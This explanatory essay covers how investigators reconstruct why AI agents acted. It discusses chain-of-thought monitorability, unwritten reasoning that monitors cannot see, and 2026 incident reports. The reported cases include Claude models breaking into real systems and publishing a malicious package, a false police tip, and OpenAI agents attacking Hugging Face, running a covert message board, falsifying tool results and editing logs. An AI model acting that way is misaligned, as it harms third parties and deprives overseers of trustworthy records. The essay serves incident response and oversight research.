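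The link from reasoning to decision was weaker. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the final pot it would have to pay to stay in), the rule it was using and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than five percentage points. The gap was about 25 points, but Haiku called instead of raising.

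Such misapplied rules accounted for 33.4% of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse for Haiku, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors. Of Haiku's misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of all decisions to 6.8% when the agent was told to apply the rule mechanically. A responder who finds a sensible rule in the log therefore can't assume that the agent followed it. But these checks only compare an agent's statements with one another, and they don't show whether the numbers it wrote down caused its decision.

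An agent may also cite evidence even though it would have taken the same action without it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness in six operational settings, and withheld the evidence that should have decided the action. Agents sometimes went ahead anyway, and they reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence. If a refund agent writes "the customer is eligible", the log can show that an eligibility record existed, but only a run without the record can show whether it affected the decision. The paper measures whether evidence was available to support an action, not whether the model relied on it.

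An agent may write that an action is risky and still take it. *Mind the GAP* tracks cases in which a model describes a risk in its reasoning and then makes the forbidden tool call. The method finds these cases by matching phrases and works only on models whose reasoning is visible, so it will miss some.

### Reasoning that never reaches the log

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training and design affect what an outside reader can learn from that text. The researchers used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains.

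They found that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gave the N tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers try to lower perplexity because a lower number generally means a better model, so the progress that makes agents more capable also lets them reason more without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture had a similar effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

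Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI reported more reassuring results in March 2026, when models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more training after the initial stage. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

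The UK's AI Security Institute also found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a broader set of 43 benchmarks and found that, without visible reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The tests differ too much to combine into one trend.

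Many decisions in an agent run, such as whether to repeat a payment, would take a person well under three minutes. A current model could make them without writing anything relevant, so a missing reason doesn't show that the model overlooked the issue. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites the counterargument that models often have to write out their reasoning to solve complex problems. If so, the written reasoning is more informative about a difficult plan than about a routine tool call, though models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning.

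### How Watson reconstructs reasons

Watson, the system that reconstructs missing reasons, works without changing the original agent's behaviour:

1. It sets up a surrogate, a copy of the agent with the same model and settings.
2. It gives the surrogate the agent's input and output and has it fill in reasoning between the two. If the model can't fill in a gap, the surrogate reasons from the input alone, and Watson discards every attempt that ends in a different output.
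3. It hides one part of the original input at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the output change, which shows how much each part mattered.
4. Another model rejects any reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the unimportant ones.
5. Watson summarises the accounts that remain.

Rombaut and colleagues tested Watson on general knowledge questions and on two agents that repair software. They report that its accounts helped with manual debugging and automatic correction.

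The third step is an experiment on the model, so its results are stronger evidence than the explanation drawn from them. If hiding "refund pending" makes the second payment much less likely, the responder has good reason to examine the compaction. The method can still miss an influence that appears twice. If the instruction to complete pending refunds is in both the task and the standing instructions, hiding only one copy may change little.

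Reconstructed reasoning needs to be labeled as inference because several lines of thought can lead to the same output. Rombaut and colleagues describe recovering steps that "could have led" to it. The agent might have repeated the payment because of the word "pending", or because it retries anything it can't confirm, and either reason would lead to the same tool call. Without the label, a newcomer could mistake a fluent paragraph from the surrogate for something the agent wrote at the time. The label should also name the model that produced the account and state what input it received.

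### What internal activations can add

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers often read them with a probe, a small program trained to predict a particular fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) used probes to read a model's activations as it solved multi-step problems. When the researchers told the model to work silently, the probes could find the first and last results but hardly any intermediate ones, which suggests the model was guessing from experience. After it was trained to reason silently, the model did compute the intermediate results. The answers looked alike in both cases, so only the activations distinguished the two processes. The models are old, but the method shows what reading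 activations could add to a diagnosis.

For the refund agent, a probe might show whether the model still represented the first payment as uncertain at step 31, but not whether this information affected the decision. To find that out, an investigator would have to change the activations and see whether the action changed.

Few responders can do any of this, because companies that sell access to a model rarely expose its activations. Storing them would also be expensive. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes a number, would produce about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for an input of 10,000 tokens. Keeping the exact input and the model version is far cheaper, and the provider can compute the activations again from these if it still has that version of the model.

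### Pointer to intent or testimony

An agent's stated reasons are worth reading because little else in a log reveals its intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring of written reasoning imperfect but promising, and want developers to protect it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given the reasoning outperformed those given only the actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. In AgentSpy's bibliography test, a small example from ordinary work, only the trajectory showed why the agent had rejected three entries.

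Those who treat an agent's written reasoning as testimony point to what it omits and to signs that it is becoming less reliable. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that training may weaken the link between reasoning and decisions. They note that rewarding answers that look good could also shape the reasoning, because the same parts of the model may produce both. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

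The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. But reasoning can predict an action without having caused it, so this training is more certain to help a monitor than someone looking for a cause.

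The two positions concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. Monitoring requires only a signal that correlates with misbehaviour, because a person can investigate after an alert. A responder who is about to change a prompt or withdraw a tool needs to know the cause, and the agent's stated reasons are not enough to establish it. Most of the monitoring research also concerns misbehaviour that a model might conceal. When an agent pays a refund twice by mistake, there is nothing to conceal, so its stated reasons may be more candid than those results suggest, but they may be just as incomplete.

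### What the log must keep

A responder can test stated reasons only against records the agent did not compose for the purpose. In the refund example, suppose the agent had written four things before the second payment:

| Statement before step 31 | What to compare it with | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 5512 is still pending" | The input context at step 31 | The compacted history supports it |
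| "The customer has not received the money" | The payment company's record | False |
| "I checked for an earlier payment" | The tool calls from step 14 to step 30 | The log contains no such check |
| "I will refund €80" | The arguments and result of the call | They match |

The first statement was false but matched the input, which suggests that the compaction introduced the error. If the input had still contained "outcome unknown", the same statement would have suggested that the model introduced it.

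The log therefore has to keep the reasoning word for word, next to the exact input, the tool call with its arguments, and the result. It should record whether the reasoning was written before, with or after the action, and whether it is the model's full reasoning or a summary from the provider. A short decision line lets software find contradictions. The log also needs boundary records for checking claims about the outside world, and the model version and settings for repeating a step with one factor changed.

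If somebody questions the model later, the log should store the question, everything in the model's context when it answered, and the time. A question such as "Did the timeout confuse you?" suggests an explanation to the model, so later readers need to know that the idea came from the investigator.

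## Incident reports: what investigators could and could not reconstruct

In July 2026, staff at Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The staff had transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and they accepted the models' stated belief that the targets were simulated. They revised that explanation within about a month.

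Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, all published reports on agent incidents in 2026. In each case the first investigators lacked something important.

| Investigator | Main records at first | What was missing | How long it stayed missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on three break-ins | Transcripts with the models' reasoning | Any test of the beliefs the models stated | About a month |
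| Anthropic, on its other tests | 141,006 transcripts | Further transcripts of runs with internet access | Until some time in August |
| Philadelphia police, on a false tip | The text of the tip | Any sign that an AI agent wrote it | At least 72 days |
| Hugging Face, on an intrusion | Logs of its own platform | The agents' owner and task | A week after the intrusion ended |
| METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI | About 80 transcripts | Most of the relevant runs, and the times of individual actions | Over two weeks for the runs; exact times for only 20 actions |

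These cases are a skewed sample. The companies chose what to publish, and a failure that nobody noticed can't appear in a report. Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent fails. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI were also only partly in the position of responders who never saw the system. They hadn't watched the runs, but they could ask the colleagues who set them up, and Anthropic could run its models again.

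### Evidence beyond the models' stated beliefs

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That judgement relied heavily on the models' reasoning. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public Python package registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had written early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but had then decided that the internet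 was not real.

By 31 August Anthropic was also blaming the models' reasoning and their willingness to cause harm. In a fuller assessment in September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It now said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

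In one of the experiments behind the new diagnosis, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model didn't address the question in 27% of its actions. But in the remaining 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, so the disagreement is still very large.

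Another experiment altered the evidence at points in the transcript and reran the model from there. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time with the original evidence and 88% of the time with stronger signs of a real system. The share of reruns in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If belief in a simulation had been driving the action, weakening that belief should have made the action rarer. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

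The position of an instruction also mattered. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last in its input context, but in only 40% if three of the model's own turns followed it. A responder who finds a clear instruction in the log therefore needs to know how far back in the context it was when the model acted.

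Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. Signs that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and the July report cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. When Anthropic reran that model, it carried on attacking in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck, which the log of a single run could not have shown.

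The September diagnosis also has weaknesses. Language models graded most of the outputs, and Claude simulated the tools' replies in the longer reruns. Anthropic's researchers also tried reading the models' activations, but describe that evidence as weak. They still trust the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. But those answers varied with how the question was presented. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

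I would put more weight on the reruns, since they changed the evidence and counted what the model did.

 A responder outside the company could seldom repeat them, because they require the exact inputs and access to the same model.

### Doubts that faded before a summary

The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, and the harness compacted its history twice. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model chose its plan, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250. It fell to nearly zero after the first compaction, at about action 870, and was still there when the model published the package at about action 1,400. It rose to around 40% after the second compaction, at about action 1,690.

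Anthropic notes these jumps but does not explain them. The first digest may have kept the conclusion that the internet was simulated and dropped the doubts about it. If so, a responder who began with that digest would see no sign that the model had once questioned the conclusion. This could happen without any intent to deceive, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence.

The responder has to compare the agent's digest with the steps it replaced, because the agent bases its later actions on the digest, as in the invented refund case.

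### Runs that nobody had searched

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found all three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

To work that fast, the company had AI agents search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These runs included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026.

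The July figure of three incidents counted only those found in the runs searched. A reader could easily have taken it for the total, and so assumed that where records were missing, nothing had happened. The report gave the number of runs reviewed, but an outsider could not have known that this number should have been larger.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

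Finding the known incidents again is a useful but limited check on the scan, because all four came from tests built by the same partner. The first stage could also miss a run in which a script contacted an outside system without leaving an address in the transcript. Because incidents were rare, even a low error rate in the second stage could produce far more false alarms than real cases. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 920 false alarms to check, compared with seven runs known to belong to the four incidents.

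Network logs from the test machines would have provided a separate check. The July report concedes that Anthropic and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked again whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic's previous response had not addressed the question.

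Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the runs had gone unread for so long. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, using automated tools. The largest gap in its monitoring work was in tests run by outside partners.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a company reviews a randomly chosen share s of its runs, and k of them contain the failure, then

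chance of reviewing at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

A 10% sample has about a 52% chance of including at least one of seven bad runs, and a 10% chance of including a failure that occurred in a single run. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic has not published its sampling rate, and they assume that the reviewer recognises the failure.

### A false tip with its record in two places

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an Anthropic test (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in as though it were a witness.

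Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report Anthropic published on 9 October. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police said the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

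Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Until then, the police had the text but no reason to connect it with an AI company, and nobody had examined Anthropic's record of the run. A detective working only from the police record might have looked for the witness. The agent's log would have shown that the form was sent, but not what the police did with it.

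Responders also need the exact wording of the model's instructions to diagnose the incident. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not banned forms in general. A responder who didn't know this might conclude that the model had ignored a ban on forms. The wording points instead to two possible causes: a gap in the instructions and the model's readiness to invent testimony. People can still disagree about whether a false homicide tip counts as "destructive".

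A search for break-ins could easily pass over this run, because the model used a public form in the way any visitor could.

### The identity of the agents

Hugging Face's staff came closest to being responders new to the system. They knew their own platform but had never seen the agents that broke into it or the task those agents were working on. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended.

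The staff used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the log was full of attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They advise other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident.

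In its first account, Hugging Face correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system and established how it got in and which credentials it had touched. Hugging Face did not identify the model, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The agents actually belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in an internal cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off.

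OpenAI did not know this either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the connection emerged on 20 July, after an alert about different activity led staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

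Each company had part of the evidence, and shared identifiers linked the parts. Hugging Face's staff could trace what the agents had done on their platform without knowing who owned the agents, but they could not have learned the agents' task from the platform logs alone.

Even with more evidence, investigators disagreed about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later timeline. The company's staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine and matched them with their own logs, which gave them a record of about 17,600 actions over five days. They inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand how the automatic scorer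 worked.

A command that opens a dataset fits either motive. METR had the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, which are more direct evidence of motive. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, and their motives may have differed.

### A complete and dated record

METR's report came from two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the test, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

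The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of their first visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one:

coverage = messages whose author is in the transcripts ÷ messages sampled.

The investigators could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced six of the same 15, which shows that such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. The 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, after allowing for authors that the search had missed. By that point the investigators had already submitted two versions of their report, both of which warned that the data might be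 incomplete.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by whether the agent had used the message board. The combined set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity. Any responder with two records of the same events can check one against the other in this way, but the check cannot detect an agent that left no trace in either.

The investigators first took "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a project phase. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name. A short glossary would probably have prevented the mistake.

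The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated them instead, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. One event seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators concluded that the time or the order of the steps was probably wrong, or that they had misclassified the event.

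Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent history. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool results. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. This is good evidence for keeping the main log where the agent can't change it.

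The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's account for some gaps. They saw no message-board activity from between 26 June and 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected server with an empty one. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing from that period.

OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says the report marks every redaction important to its conclusions. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

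### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

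On 4 July, the agents used that server so heavily that it became unavailable. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline and fixed the weakness, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was. Agents set up a new board on 8 July.

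The responders correctly identified the source of the scanning and the compromised server. But in July, the leaders had not made the connection to what others had seen in May and June. A record linking incidents that involved the same server would have made that connection easier to see. Grayson's engineers similarly needed to know about a change made earlier in the week.

Better records might not have been enough. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board and still let the run continue. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but the staff on call in June had to judge one alert without knowing what would follow.

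### Analysts that adopted the agent's view

Many of the transcripts at OpenAI were millions of tokens long, so METR's investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

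METR also found that the analysing agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the episode, it replied that the first analysis might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. A responder who started from either account would have had to read the original steps to see what had happened.

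The investigators saw no sign that the analysing agents were lying, though they doubt they would have caught a lie. They expect that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in monitors that flag dangerous runs by reading the models' reasoning. In tests after the incidents, these monitors caught every case except the Mythos 5 one, where the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A separate set of monitors, built to block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour.

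The monitors made the same mistake that Anthropic's staff had made in July. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result alone did better, which suggests having at least one reader, human or model, read the tool results before seeing the agent's explanation of them. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves diagnoses.
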